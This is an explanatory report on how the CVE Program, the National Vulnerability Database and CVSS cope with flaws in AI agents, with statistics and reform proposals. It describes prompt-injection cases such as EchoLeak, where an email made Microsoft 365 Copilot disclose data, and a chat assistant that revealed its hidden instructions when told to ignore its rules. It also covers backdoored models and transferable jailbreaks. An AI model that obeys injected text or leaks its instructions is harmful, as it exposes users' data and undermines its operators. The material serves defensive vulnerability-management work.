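# Whether CVE, the National Vulnerability Database and CVSS can keep up with flaws in AI agents

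## How a software flaw gets a number, a description and a score

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public register of known security flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw gets a unique number, such as CVE-2025-32711, so that the product's maker, the researcher who found the flaw and the administrator who has to deal with it know they are discussing the same one. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies every entry and adds details in a form that security tools can process. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a method for rating a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The NVD alone had about 300,000 unique users in the month before 7 April 2026, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

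Each entry in the register is a vulnerability, which is roughly a weakness in a product that lets someone read what should be secret, change what should not be changed, or stop the product from working (violating its confidentiality, integrity or availability). The typical vulnerability is a small mistake in code, such as a missing check on the length of an input, and the system of numbers, product names and scores developed around mistakes of that sort. AI now strains this system in two ways. AI tools find flaws quickly, which adds to the number of entries, and AI products sometimes behave wrongly when nobody can point to a mistake in the code. Whether the three services can cope depends on the details of how they work, which are easiest to see by following one flaw through them.

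### A flaw in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) together with software that connects it to tools and data so that it can take actions. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used example, works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office applications, and uses a person's own emails and documents to answer questions and draft text. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found that an outsider could extract data from Copilot by sending the user an email, even if the user clicked on nothing. Copilot treated part of the message as instructions and disclosed information it had access to. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

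The technique behind EchoLeak is prompt injection, which means placing text in what a model reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that this mixing of trusted and untrusted data was "the basic design flaw" of agents, and that a lasting repair would need either a redesign or a set of ad hoc controls. The software developer Simon Willison had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) argued that it appears whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way for data to leave.

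### The number and the record

Aim reported EchoLeak to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates security reports about Microsoft products. A flaw in a small open-source library would have taken a different route, because the CVE Program divides the job of numbering flaws among several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Each may assign numbers, called CVE IDs, within a scope it must state in advance. Many CNAs are suppliers that cover their own products. Others are open-source foundations, national response teams, research groups or firms that run bug bounties. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, the first opportunity to assign an ID. It loses this right if it accepts requests only on terms that would interfere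 with assigning an ID and publishing the record. If no CNA covers the product, or the responsible one declines, a CNA of Last Resort (CNA-LR) can assign the ID.

Microsoft is a CNA, so the company that had shipped the flaw also decided that it merited a number and wrote the description. This is the normal arrangement, and it makes some sense because hardly anyone outside Microsoft could see how Copilot worked (Aim's researchers had spent about three months reverse engineering it). But it means the official record of a flaw in a hosted AI service contains more or less what the supplier chooses to include.

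The copy of the record held by GCVE (2025), a vulnerability-numbering project in Luxembourg, shows that Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April 2025. A reserved ID is a number with no public content yet. Gruss said the company first tried to fix the flaw that month and found further problems in May. Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The GCVE copy shows that Microsoft published the CVE Record, the structured entry that goes with the ID, on 11 June at 13:22 UTC. Aim released its research the same day. Gruss told Goldman that five months from report to disclosure was "on the (very) high side". He attributed some of that time to the problem's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

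Microsoft's published record is short. One sentence attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The record also contains the product's name, a link to Microsoft's advisory, a weakness type, a severity score and a tag marking the product as an exclusively hosted service, meaning it runs only on the supplier's machines. Nothing in the record shows that the hostile text arrived by email.

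Many reports never get this far. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a CNA can mark an ID as rejected, for instance when the problem does not qualify or the reporter withdraws the report, and a supplier who contests a published flaw can have the record marked as disputed.

A small central organisation with a single funder supports the CNAs. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs the CVE Program as its secretariat. It is also one of the CNAs of last resort and one of the two bodies at the top of the hierarchy that supervises the other CNAs. The second top-level body is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, which sponsors the programme. In April 2026, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was working to become a third and hoped to do so by early 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity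 Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026). CNAs bear their own costs, but the US government has been the programme's only funder since it began in 1999. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* treats this as a reason for other countries to contribute. In 2025 the funding looked likely to stop before the programme got a last-minute reprieve, as O'Flaherty (2026) recalls in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*.

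### What the NVD adds

A CVE Record documents that a flaw exists. To act on thousands of records a month, an organisation needs to sort them by machine, and the NVD has been responsible for supplying the data for that since 2005. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the database, and contractors do the analysis. CISA used to help fund the work, paying nearly $3.8 million, about half the total, in the 2023 fiscal year, but it did not renew its support for 2024. The contract for the analysis lapsed in February 2024, starting a backlog that NIST has never cleared.

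The copying is automatic and takes about an hour. EchoLeak appeared in the NVD at 14:15 UTC on 11 June, 53 minutes after Microsoft published it. Then comes the human part, enrichment, which consists of four activities:

1. **References.** Analysts read the material linked in the record, search the web for anything else that is public, and tag each link by type, for example as a supplier's advisory or a patch.
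2. **Weakness type.** They choose an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of the types of weakness that cause vulnerabilities.
3. **Severity.** They rate a set of attributes, such as whether an attacker can work over a network and how much confidential data is at stake. The string of ratings is the CVSS vector, and a formula turns it into the score. FIRST, an international association of security response teams supported by its members, maintains the system.
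4. **Affected products.** They write a statement of which products and versions have the flaw, using the machine-readable names of the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE).

A second member of the team checks the result before NIST publishes it. The team works from public information, and there may be very little of it for a flaw inside a hosted service. NIST's score can differ from the vendor's, as it did for EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored at 9.3 and NIST at 7.5. Since April 2026 NIST has stopped routinely adding its own score where a CNA has supplied one. It now prioritizes enriching records of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that meets a US definition of "critical". Other records still appear in the database, but NIST (2026) files them as lowest priority and sets no date for enriching them unless somebody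 asks.

The weakness type assigned to a flaw affects whether people can find it, as EchoLeak shows. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a mirror of the NVD entry from August 2025, lists EchoLeak under CWE-77, the type for command injection. The current record lists it under CWE-74, a broader family covering all kinds of injection. The catalogue has had a specific entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since 2024, but neither record uses it, so anyone searching for prompt-injection flaws by that type would miss the best-known one. This may not be a mistake. Under the guidance reproduced in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, a different entry may fit when the hostile text comes from a third-party source, as it did here. But CIRCL listed only 29 records under the prompt-injection type in mid-November 2026, which is evidently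 not a full count of such flaws.

### How a scanner uses the record

Most organisations check the NVD with a scanner, a tool that compares their installed software with the database's lists of affected products. The scanner matches products by their CPE names. The CPE name in EchoLeak's entry is `cpe:2.3:a:microsoft:365_copilot:-:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`, where "a" stands for application, the supplier and product follow, and a dash replaces the usual version number.

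A flaw in installed software better shows what the names are for. Many Java programs use a component called Log4j to write their logs, and a serious flaw in it, CVE-2021-44228, became public in 2021. Minimus' *What NIST's NVD Changes Mean for Vulnerability Management* gives one of the CPE statements for the flaw, which covers versions from 2.0.1 up to but not including 2.3.1. If a company's inventory contains Log4j 2.3.0, the scanner finds the same supplier and product in both lists, checks that 2.3.0 falls within the range, and raises an alert. That statement alone would not trigger an alert for 2.3.1.

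Without a CPE statement, the record still has its number and description, and may have a severity score of 10, but a scanner that relies on CPE names has nothing to compare and raises no alert. The administrator sees the same result as if there were no vulnerable software. The supplier's own wording in the CVE Record is a poor substitute, because a product can go by several names and matching requires a single name. NIST therefore keeps an authoritative dictionary of CPE names, and its analysts spend more time on this task than on any other. Some suppliers try to write the statements themselves, but the Inspector General found that even large organisations struggled with the required format, so analysts had to redo the work.

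EchoLeak's entry in the NVD had no product name for four weeks, until analysts added it on 10 July 2025. The delay harmed nobody, because Microsoft had repaired Copilot on its own servers, customers had no update to install, and the advisory was published only for transparency, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* explained. The same delay would matter a good deal for an agent that companies install and update themselves.

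A scanner can easily return more alerts than a team can handle, so several other services help teams decide which flaws to fix first. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Catalog lists flaws that attackers have used, which US federal civilian agencies must fix within two weeks. Since May 2024 CISA has also run Vulnrichment, an enrichment programme that overlaps heavily with the NVD's. Vulnrichment stopped supplying CPE statements in December 2024, which left NIST as the only government source of them. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CISA developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to SecurityWeek, sorts flaws by factors such as whether anyone is exploiting them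 and whether an attacker could automate the attack.

CISA's SSVC entry for EchoLeak lists no known exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and total technical impact. EchoLeak's EPSS value on 16 November 2026 was about 7%, higher than that of 94% of scored flaws. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) covers another Copilot flaw, which had an EPSS value of 0.7% in August 2026, near the middle of the ranking. EchoLeak's 7% is strange because Microsoft had fixed the flaw for every customer more than a year before. Perhaps SSVC and EPSS rest on the assumption that some users have yet to patch their software.

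### Three kinds of AI-related flaw

People use the phrase "AI vulnerability" for at least three things, and they strain different parts of this machinery.

When AI finds a flaw in ordinary software, only the discovery involves AI. A memory error that an AI tool finds in a web browser is the same error a person might have found, and its record needs the same fields. But there are more flaws to record. O'Flaherty reports that more than 67,000 CVE Records had been published by mid-September 2026, gives a forecast of 96,000 for the year, and says AI-assisted research is driving the increase. CNAs and NVD analysts have more records to process, but they know how to process each one.

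Ordinary coding flaws in AI products, by contrast, fit the system easily, because the product has version numbers, the supplier can correct the code, and a scanner can tell a corrected version from an uncorrected one. *The AI Factor*, a survey by the security vendor Black Kite, includes two examples. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a flaw in 2025 that opened a path from a web browser into a developer's editing software (CVE-2025-52882). MCP Remote, a connector between AI applications and outside services, had one that let an attacker run arbitrary commands on the computer (CVE-2025-6514). Programmers were making both kinds of mistake long before language models.

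A behavioural failure occurs when a model or agent does something it should not in response to some inputs, and no particular line of code is at fault. An attacker may provoke the failure, as in prompt injection, but it can also happen without one. For example, an agent might misread an ordinary request and delete a folder of contracts. It is far from clear that such an accident belongs in a register of security flaws.

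Coding flaws and behavioural failures overlap, as two records from November 2026 show. Both come under CWE-1427. One concerns REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden instructions to a user who told it to ignore its rules (CVE-2026-126767). The record names the affected versions and the address at which the assistant receives its input, but no faulty function and no patch. The other concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source project (CVE-2026-123653), and identifies the function and source file at fault, the patch and the first corrected version. The patch presumably closed one route by which hostile text could reach the model, but left the model as easy to mislead as before. EchoLeak involved both kinds of failure. The model followed the instructions in the email, which was a behavioural failure, but the data got out because the ordinary software Microsoft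 used to safeguard the model also failed. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a later flaw in the same product, as a combination of prompt injection and conventional web security flaws.

Statistics tend to mix coding mistakes with behavioural failures such as prompt injection. Black Kite cites a count by the security company Trend Micro of 2,130 "AI-related" CVEs in 2025, up from about 1,600 the year before. Black Kite's own list of notable AI-related cases puts EchoLeak next to the coding mistakes in Claude Code and MCP Remote. A rise in the total could mean that more companies are shipping AI products with ordinary bugs, or that more people are reporting prompt injection, and these problems need different remedies. A supplier who corrects a coding mistake can usually say which version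 is free of it. In a behavioural failure, the same hostile text may work on one attempt and not on the next, and a supplier may make it work less often without being able to name a version in which it cannot work.

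## Three views of what should be done

CVE lists flaws by product and version, so it has no obvious place for a failure that a supplier can make rarer but cannot remove. It also already receives more ordinary entries than the NVD's analysts can process. People who work with CVE disagree about how to respond. Some would keep it to its current job and leave out most misbehaviour by AI models. Others think the institutions behind it need rebuilding regardless of AI. A third group, mostly AI researchers, wants a reporting system designed for AI failures.

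### Keep the system to its job

Jerry Gamblin, of the security company Empirical Security, thinks the alarm about the number of entries is misplaced. Gamblin made the case in July 2026 at an online forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, in a talk with the title "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", which the CVE Program (2026) summarised in its notes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. CVE exists to give each flaw a name that everyone can use.
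2. The list is growing because more organisations look for flaws and report them, including flaws that nobody would have documented before.
3. Only a small share of the entries calls for urgent action.
4. So a longer list does not by itself show that flaws are becoming unmanageable, and it may well show that reporting is improving.

Gamblin would rather track how many flaws attackers exploit and how well organisations fix them. In Gamblin's view, words like "tsunami" themselves do some harm because they lead managers and vendors to respond unproductively.

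The growth in the number of CNAs gives the second premise some support. The Stack counted 367 in the spring of 2024, and the Institute for Security and Technology counted more than 450 in October 2025. This growth doesn't show how many of the extra entries came from the new CNAs. Two other speakers at the forum backed the third premise. Robert Hansen, of Rude Evidence, said that published vulnerabilities were growing much faster than the ones attackers use. Ray Carney, of the scanner company Tenable, pointed out that a CVE Record establishes that a flaw exists but not whether a given organisation should fix it first.

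All this is more reassuring for people who read the register than for people who write its entries. Participants at the same forum described tenfold or greater increases in incoming reports, including many duplicates and false alarms. A false alarm caught in time gets no CVE Record, so it adds nothing to the total that Gamblin tells people not to worry about, but someone still has to read it, try to reproduce it and explain why it is wrong. The third premise, that few entries are urgent, helps only if readers can find the urgent ones, and for that someone has to supply product names and evidence of exploitation.

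Gamblin's argument concerns the number of entries, while NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* addresses what should count as an entry. It presents the thinking of the company's AI red team (staff who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses). A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, sit in a file that does nothing until other software loads it. NVIDIA locates vulnerabilities in that other software, which includes the framework that loads the weights and the application that handles users' sessions and data. Someone who proposes a CVE ID for a model is usually describing a flaw in this surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical property such as a tendency to memorise training data.

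Some cases are easy to sort this way. Certain model files use a Python format called pickle, which can run code hidden in the file as soon as a program opens it. Converting the model to a safer format removes the danger and leaves the model itself as it was, so the ID should go to the framework. For harder cases NVIDIA asks two questions:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function, which is to turn inputs into outputs (inference), in a way that violates a security property?
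2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that a CVE ID would help users find and fix it, or would the ID only restate a type of attack that works on all models?

On this account, the answer to both questions is almost always no. Suppose an attacker copies a commercial model by sending it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. The original model answered normally each time, so it did not fail at its function. Any model that answers unlimited questions is open to the same attack, so an ID for this one would give its users nothing to act on. The operator could limit the questions or return less detailed output, but both are changes to the application.

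NVIDIA compares such attacks to blind SQL injection, an old way of stealing data through a website. If a website passes whatever a visitor types straight to its database, an attacker can type a query in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The query might ask whether the administrator's password begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. The site never displays the password, but the page may load differently depending on the answer, so the attacker can work out the whole password by asking enough questions. The database works as intended, and the flaw is in the application that let the attacker query it. NVIDIA concludes that when someone manipulates a model with hostile inputs, any CVE ID should likewise go to the application that let the inputs through.

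The comparison seems weaker for prompt injection than for copying a model. A programmer can reliably stop SQL injection by sending the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text never runs as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, which receive instructions and documents as one sequence of text. An agent's programmer can filter hostile text and restrict what the model can do, and the restrictions may work well. But if the flaw is failing to detect malicious inputs, every application that gives a language model text from strangers has it.

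NVIDIA allows one exception, for models that somebody has deliberately backdoored. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping malicious examples into the training data. A backdoored image classifier, for example, works normally until a hidden trigger appears in a picture, and then mislabels it. Because the damage is in one identifiable set of weights, those weights may deserve a CVE ID, though checking where models and data come from would often be a better way to deal with the problem.

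The first question doesn't seem to justify this exception. NVIDIA says that a jailbroken model (one that a user has got past its restrictions with a clever prompt) has not failed, because it applies its weights exactly as training left them. A backdoored model does the same. If the backdoored model counts as failing because its makers intended something else, then the jailbroken model fails too, since its makers trained it to refuse. The second question separates the two cases better, because a backdoor belongs to one set of weights, while models in general can be jailbroken in some way.

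In practice, this position mainly rules out IDs for prompts that make a bare model ignore its instructions. Copilot is an application, so EchoLeak could keep its ID, and presumably so could the flaws in REMS and DeepSeek-Reasonix.

### Rebuild the public institutions

Before 1999, security tools and databases each used their own names for flaws. The Institute for Security and Technology recalls an example from CVE's founders, a 1991 flaw that let outsiders into shared files. One database listed it as "nfs-guess" and a scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check", while an official advisory covered it with several other flaws under a title that included neither name. Anyone who wanted to know whether these were the same flaw had to compare the descriptions.

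The case for rebuilding starts from the value of CVE's common list of flaws, which benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing for it. No company therefore has much reason to fund it. A software maker that contributed would be subsidising its competitors, and it would be worse if the company got an advantage in return, because that would probably involve favourable treatment of its own flaws. The money therefore has to come mainly from governments and philanthropy, and if one government supplies all of it, the system depends on that government's budget and contracting. The CVE Program nearly stopped for this reason in 2025, and the NVD's analysis stopped in 2024.

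In April 2024, two months after the NVD's contract lapsed, more than 50 security professionals wrote an open letter to members of Congress and the Secretary of Commerce. According to The Stack, they asked for urgent action on the backlog and for a plan that public and private organisations would develop in the open, with a period for public comment. They also complained of older problems, including a lack of support for standard file formats and severity scores that duplicated or contradicted each other. The backlog grew from 13,000 records in February 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*.

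Reformers differ on how much needs to change. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) says NIST should coordinate better with other agencies, modernise its infrastructure and win back the trust of security professionals. Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* puts more weight on funding, treating the NVD as a public good in which the United States invests too little. In August 2026 NIST asked for comments on modernising the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit that Zabierek and Lord launched in November. They called for structural changes to the whole CVE ecosystem, arguing that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of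 managing vulnerabilities.

The same three authors had set out a detailed plan a year earlier, in the 2025 blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, before NIST cut back its enrichment. The plan calls for much more than a bigger budget for NIST. They doubt that government contractors should be doing most of the NVD's work. The CVE Program accepts records that lack the affected versions, the weakness type or a severity score, and the NVD's analysts then research details that the supplier often knew from the start. Their additions do not flow back into the CVE Record, so there are in effect two versions of each entry. The blueprint would have the CVE Program set a higher minimum for records, with strict formats that reject anything else, and make the CNAs meet it, because software makers know the names of their own products better than the government does.

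Suppliers struggle to write CPE names. The blueprint attributes much of this to the format itself and to NIST's central dictionary, a model it calls obsolete now that there are so many CNAs.

A more serious worry is that suppliers will play down the severity of their own flaws. The blueprint argues that the scores are public, and that if customers and researchers repeatedly caught a company doing this, it would lose more than it gained. EchoLeak offers a little support, since Microsoft scored its own flaw higher than NIST did. But the blueprint also concedes that regulation can reward a low score, because flaws that count as higher risk may bring extra duties to report and repair. Outsiders also need to examine a product to catch its supplier underscoring flaws, and hardly any of them can examine a hosted agent like Copilot.

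The rest of the plan is about who controls the list. The CVE Board can only advise MITRE. Its full members have no fixed terms, several have served since 1999, and the United States is the only government with a seat. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a new legal entity, the Global Vulnerability Catalog, to take over the existing records and IDs. Its board would have real authority and would include several governments, along with software makers, users and researchers. The catalogue would mainly assign IDs and keep the records. National or regional programmes would build on it, for instance by tracking which flaws attackers are exploiting in a given country or by advising specific industries.

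CISA also wants stronger institutions, but it wants to lead them. In September 2025 it argued that it has the mandate to run the CVE Program and is accountable to the American people, whereas private stewards would face conflicts of interest. This is a stronger argument against handing the programme to a company than against handing it to a body that several governments fund and oversee. The Luxembourg project GCVE instead lets independent organisations issue numbers without a central authority. The blueprint warns that this could bring back the confusion of the 1990s.

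The blueprint mostly raises questions about AI. It lists prompt injection among the gaps in CVE's coverage and says the programme has no clear strategy for it. It leaves the new catalogue to settle whether a weakness caused by insufficient training, rather than a coding error, should get a CVE ID. You could therefore accept the whole plan and still agree with NVIDIA about which AI failures belong in the list.

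### Record AI failures in a system made for them

One argument for a separate system is that people who find a flaw may not know where to report it. AI researchers repeatedly asked Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) where to report flaws that involved several developers. Often the right course was to report to each developer separately, on forms that required different information. The team consulted 49 experts and compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security organisations and AI incident databases. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Google's vulnerability programme accepted three of the company's four categories of prompt attack, and reports of the other had to go elsewhere.

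Better forms might fix some of this, and a better form would not need a separate system. The stronger reasons have to do with the failures themselves. One attack may work on many models at once. In 2023, for example, Zou and colleagues found that strings of text they had worked out on openly available models could also make commercial chatbots comply with harmful requests. A typical coding flaw has one supplier who needs to hear about it. Here every developer of a similar model does, and Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to contact them all. (By their own count, 8 of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, so the problem may be less severe than their summary makes it sound.)

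Several companies may also share responsibility for a single failure. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface, or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. If an agent in Cursor misbehaves, the cause might lie in the model, in the editor's instructions to it, or in a tool that a third company connected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that testers concentrate on the model and neglect failures that emerge from its interactions with users and its surroundings. NVIDIA also thinks people focus too much on the model, but it concludes that reports should go to the application's maker, which is little help when nobody knows yet which component is to blame.

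Many of these failures also have no patch, although retraining or a filter may lower the attack success rate (the share of attempts that work in a specified test). An administrator then has nothing to install but could still use advice on what to keep the agent away from. A developer could use a way to check whether the attack still works.

Finally, some failures have nothing to do with security. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who mention a certain medicine, its developer ought to know, even though nobody attacked it and no data leaked. Longpre and colleagues therefore use the term "flaws", which covers much more than vulnerabilities. A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. They based this definition partly on earlier work on coordinated flaw disclosure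 by Cattell and colleagues (2024) and Longpre and colleagues (2025). Coordinated disclosure is a long-standing custom in security. The finder tells the supplier privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. The proposal would extend this custom to flaws of every kind, through a system that accepts them all, sorts them early and can send one report to everyone concerned.

The definition's breadth is also a weakness. Almost any complaint about a chatbot describes a violation of somebody's implicit policy, and somebody has to decide which complaints deserve a developer's time. CNAs are already struggling with plausible reports that turn out to be worthless, and a system that is easier to use and accepts more kinds of report could attract more of them. A thirteenth reporting system might also add to the fragmentation. Longpre and colleagues hope to avoid this by connecting the existing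 systems instead of replacing them, and they developed FLARE-AI with MITRE, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. But the recipients of a single report could still give the flaw different names, much as security tools and databases did in the 1990s.

### Where the views are compatible

Much of what these proposals recommend is compatible. Gamblin thinks CVE is for naming flaws, and the Global Vulnerability Catalog would do little more than that. NVIDIA wants the general weaknesses of models kept out of CVE, and FLARE-AI would give people somewhere to report them. EchoLeak, for example, could go through both systems. The flaw in Copilot would get a CVE ID from a register with secure funding, and a separate report could warn the makers of other assistants about the technique.

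The people behind these views also overlap. Gamblin reviewed the Institute for Security and Technology's blueprint before publication, though this did not imply endorsement. Bob Lord, who co-wrote the blueprint, helped run the forum at which Gamblin spoke. The experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted included someone from NVIDIA, and the security professionals among them insisted that any new system should work with CVE and CWE.

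### Where they part

They disagree first about why the list is growing. Gamblin thinks the main reason is better reporting. Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, partly agree, since they say the defects that AI finds have been in published code for years and are the same types that topped the lists 20 years ago. If that is the only reason, the surge could ease once AI tools have worked through the old code. But the blueprint that Lord and Zabierek wrote with Leiserson in 2025 gave another reason to expect more vulnerabilities, at least in the short term. Language models were helping people write far more software, and the security of the resulting code was improving only marginally. That growth would continue as long as the new code has flaws.

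The disagreement about capacity is partly about who should do the work. If few entries are urgent, as Gamblin holds, analysts can leave most of the others alone, and NIST's decision in April 2026 to enrich only certain records looks sensible. If defenders need complete data on every flaw, someone has to produce it, and the reformers disagree about whether to pay NIST to do so or require suppliers to. A separate system for AI flaws would reduce the number of reports CNAs handle, but it would need its own assessors, probably with expertise that is already scarce.

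The clearest conflict over eligibility concerns a failure that belongs to a model and appears in every product that uses it. NVIDIA would not give it a CVE ID unless somebody had planted it, because the ID would not help anyone fix anything. Longpre and colleagues would want it reported because it affects so many products. The two positions are compatible as long as the second system exists and people use it. Otherwise, refusing a CVE ID may leave the failure with no public record.

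Severity scores are a problem for every side. The signatories of the 2024 letter objected to conflicting scores, and the Institute for Security and Technology would leave scoring to suppliers, whose judgment people may not trust. Gamblin's emphasis on exploitation suggests that the score matters less than whether attackers are using the flaw. Some of the academics who advised Longpre and colleagues said a rating should distinguish harm to an individual from harm to society. CVSS deals with effects on systems and data, so it works reasonably well for a chatbot that leaks one person's address but not for one that gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people.

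The last disagreement is about what a record should contain. Gamblin's purposes require little more than a number and enough description to identify the flaw. The Institute for Security and Technology wants each record to give the product, versions, weakness type and score in strict formats, so that a scanner can use it on the day it appears. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a failure they need to know the model and its version, how the user accessed it and even where the user was, since laws differ from place to place. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box.

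## How much of the growth in recorded flaws comes from AI

Better reporting, AI tools that find old defects and more AI-written code would all make the CVE list longer, so we can't tell from its length alone which of them matters most. The dates of the records are more informative, because the list grew fairly steadily for years and then more than doubled in a single year.

### Totals since 2020

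Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from a research group that studies AI progress, draws on the CVE Program's own repository. It dates each record by its publication, which may come long after somebody found the flaw. The monthly figures add up as follows:

| Year | CVE Records published | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | |
| 2021 | 19,862 | +39% |
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
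| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% |

Growth was unremarkable in the first quarter of 2026, which had 23% more records than the same quarter of 2025. The monthly count then rose from 5,649 in April to 9,756 in July and 17,223 in November. November's count was more than four times the monthly average for 2025.

Other counts for recent years are close to Epoch's. Gamblin's total for 2025 was 48,171, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, and Trend Micro (2026) gives 48,185. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that milestone on 18 November, about when Epoch's count would have reached it. Epoch's 2020 figure is probably too low, since the usual total for that year is roughly 18,300. Its dataset starts in 2020 and may leave out records that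 CNAs published that year under older IDs, such as CVE-2019 numbers. That would explain why it has only 621 records for January 2020.

NIST has stated that submissions to the NVD "increased 263%" between 2020 and 2025, and CISA repeated the figure in September, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports. But published records rose from about 18,300 in 2020 to about 48,200 in 2025, so the 2025 total was 263% of the 2020 total, and the increase was about 163%. An increase of 263% would have brought the 2025 total to about 66,400. (Epoch's low figure for 2020 would give 235%, which matches neither percentage.) Submissions and published records may not be exactly the same thing, but they could hardly differ by 18,000 in one year.

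High CVE numbers also make the list look longer than it is. *CVE* (Rijo, 2026) used CVE-2026-109618 as an example on 21 October, when CNAs had published fewer than 89,000 records that year by Epoch's count. The number in CVE-2026-126767, the REMS record from November, is about 20,000 higher than the year's total at the end of that month. CNAs reserve IDs before they have anything to publish, often in batches, and some of those IDs never become records. The year in an ID isn't always the year of publication either, so a record published in January may have an ID from the previous year.

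### What the forecasters expected

FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, also forecasts the number of CVE Records. In February 2026 it forecast a median of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*. It also called 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible", Computer Weekly reported. By April, Gamblin, who works on FIRST's forecasts, expected 70,135. The Inspector General expected the total to surpass 60,000, which was correct but too cautious. In June, FIRST updated its forecast to roughly 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

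If CNAs published at an even pace within each month, the count passed 60,000 in the first week of September, FIRST's June figure about two weeks later, and Gamblin's before the end of the month. In mid-November it passed the forecast of 96,000 that CISA had cited in September. At November's pace, the count will end the year near 124,000, above the top of FIRST's very wide interval.

The forecast errors are a poor guide to when the surge began. FIRST's February forecast had a published median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026. A third of that is about 19,800, and Epoch has 20,264 records for January to April, so by this rough comparison the year was almost exactly on course until the end of April. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reported that publications in those months ran 46% above FIRST's forecast, and other writers repeated the figure as a sign of the AI surge, but it used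 an annual forecast of 43,757 instead of the published median.

### The case for AI as the main cause

CVE Records have no standard tag for flaws that AI discovered, so nobody can count them directly. A cruder method is to compare the 2026 total with what earlier growth rates would have produced. The CVE list grew by 20% in 2025 and by 40% in 2024, its fastest year before 2026. Growth within that range would have produced between 57,000 and 67,000 records in 2026. The actual total was above 109,000 by 5 December. The excess of 42,000 to 52,000 records is about 70% to 85% of the increase over 2025.

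This excess doesn't measure AI's contribution, because other things may also have changed in 2026, and AI tools may have helped people find some of the flaws in earlier years. But any explanation of the growth has to account for why the excess is about this large and why it appeared after April.

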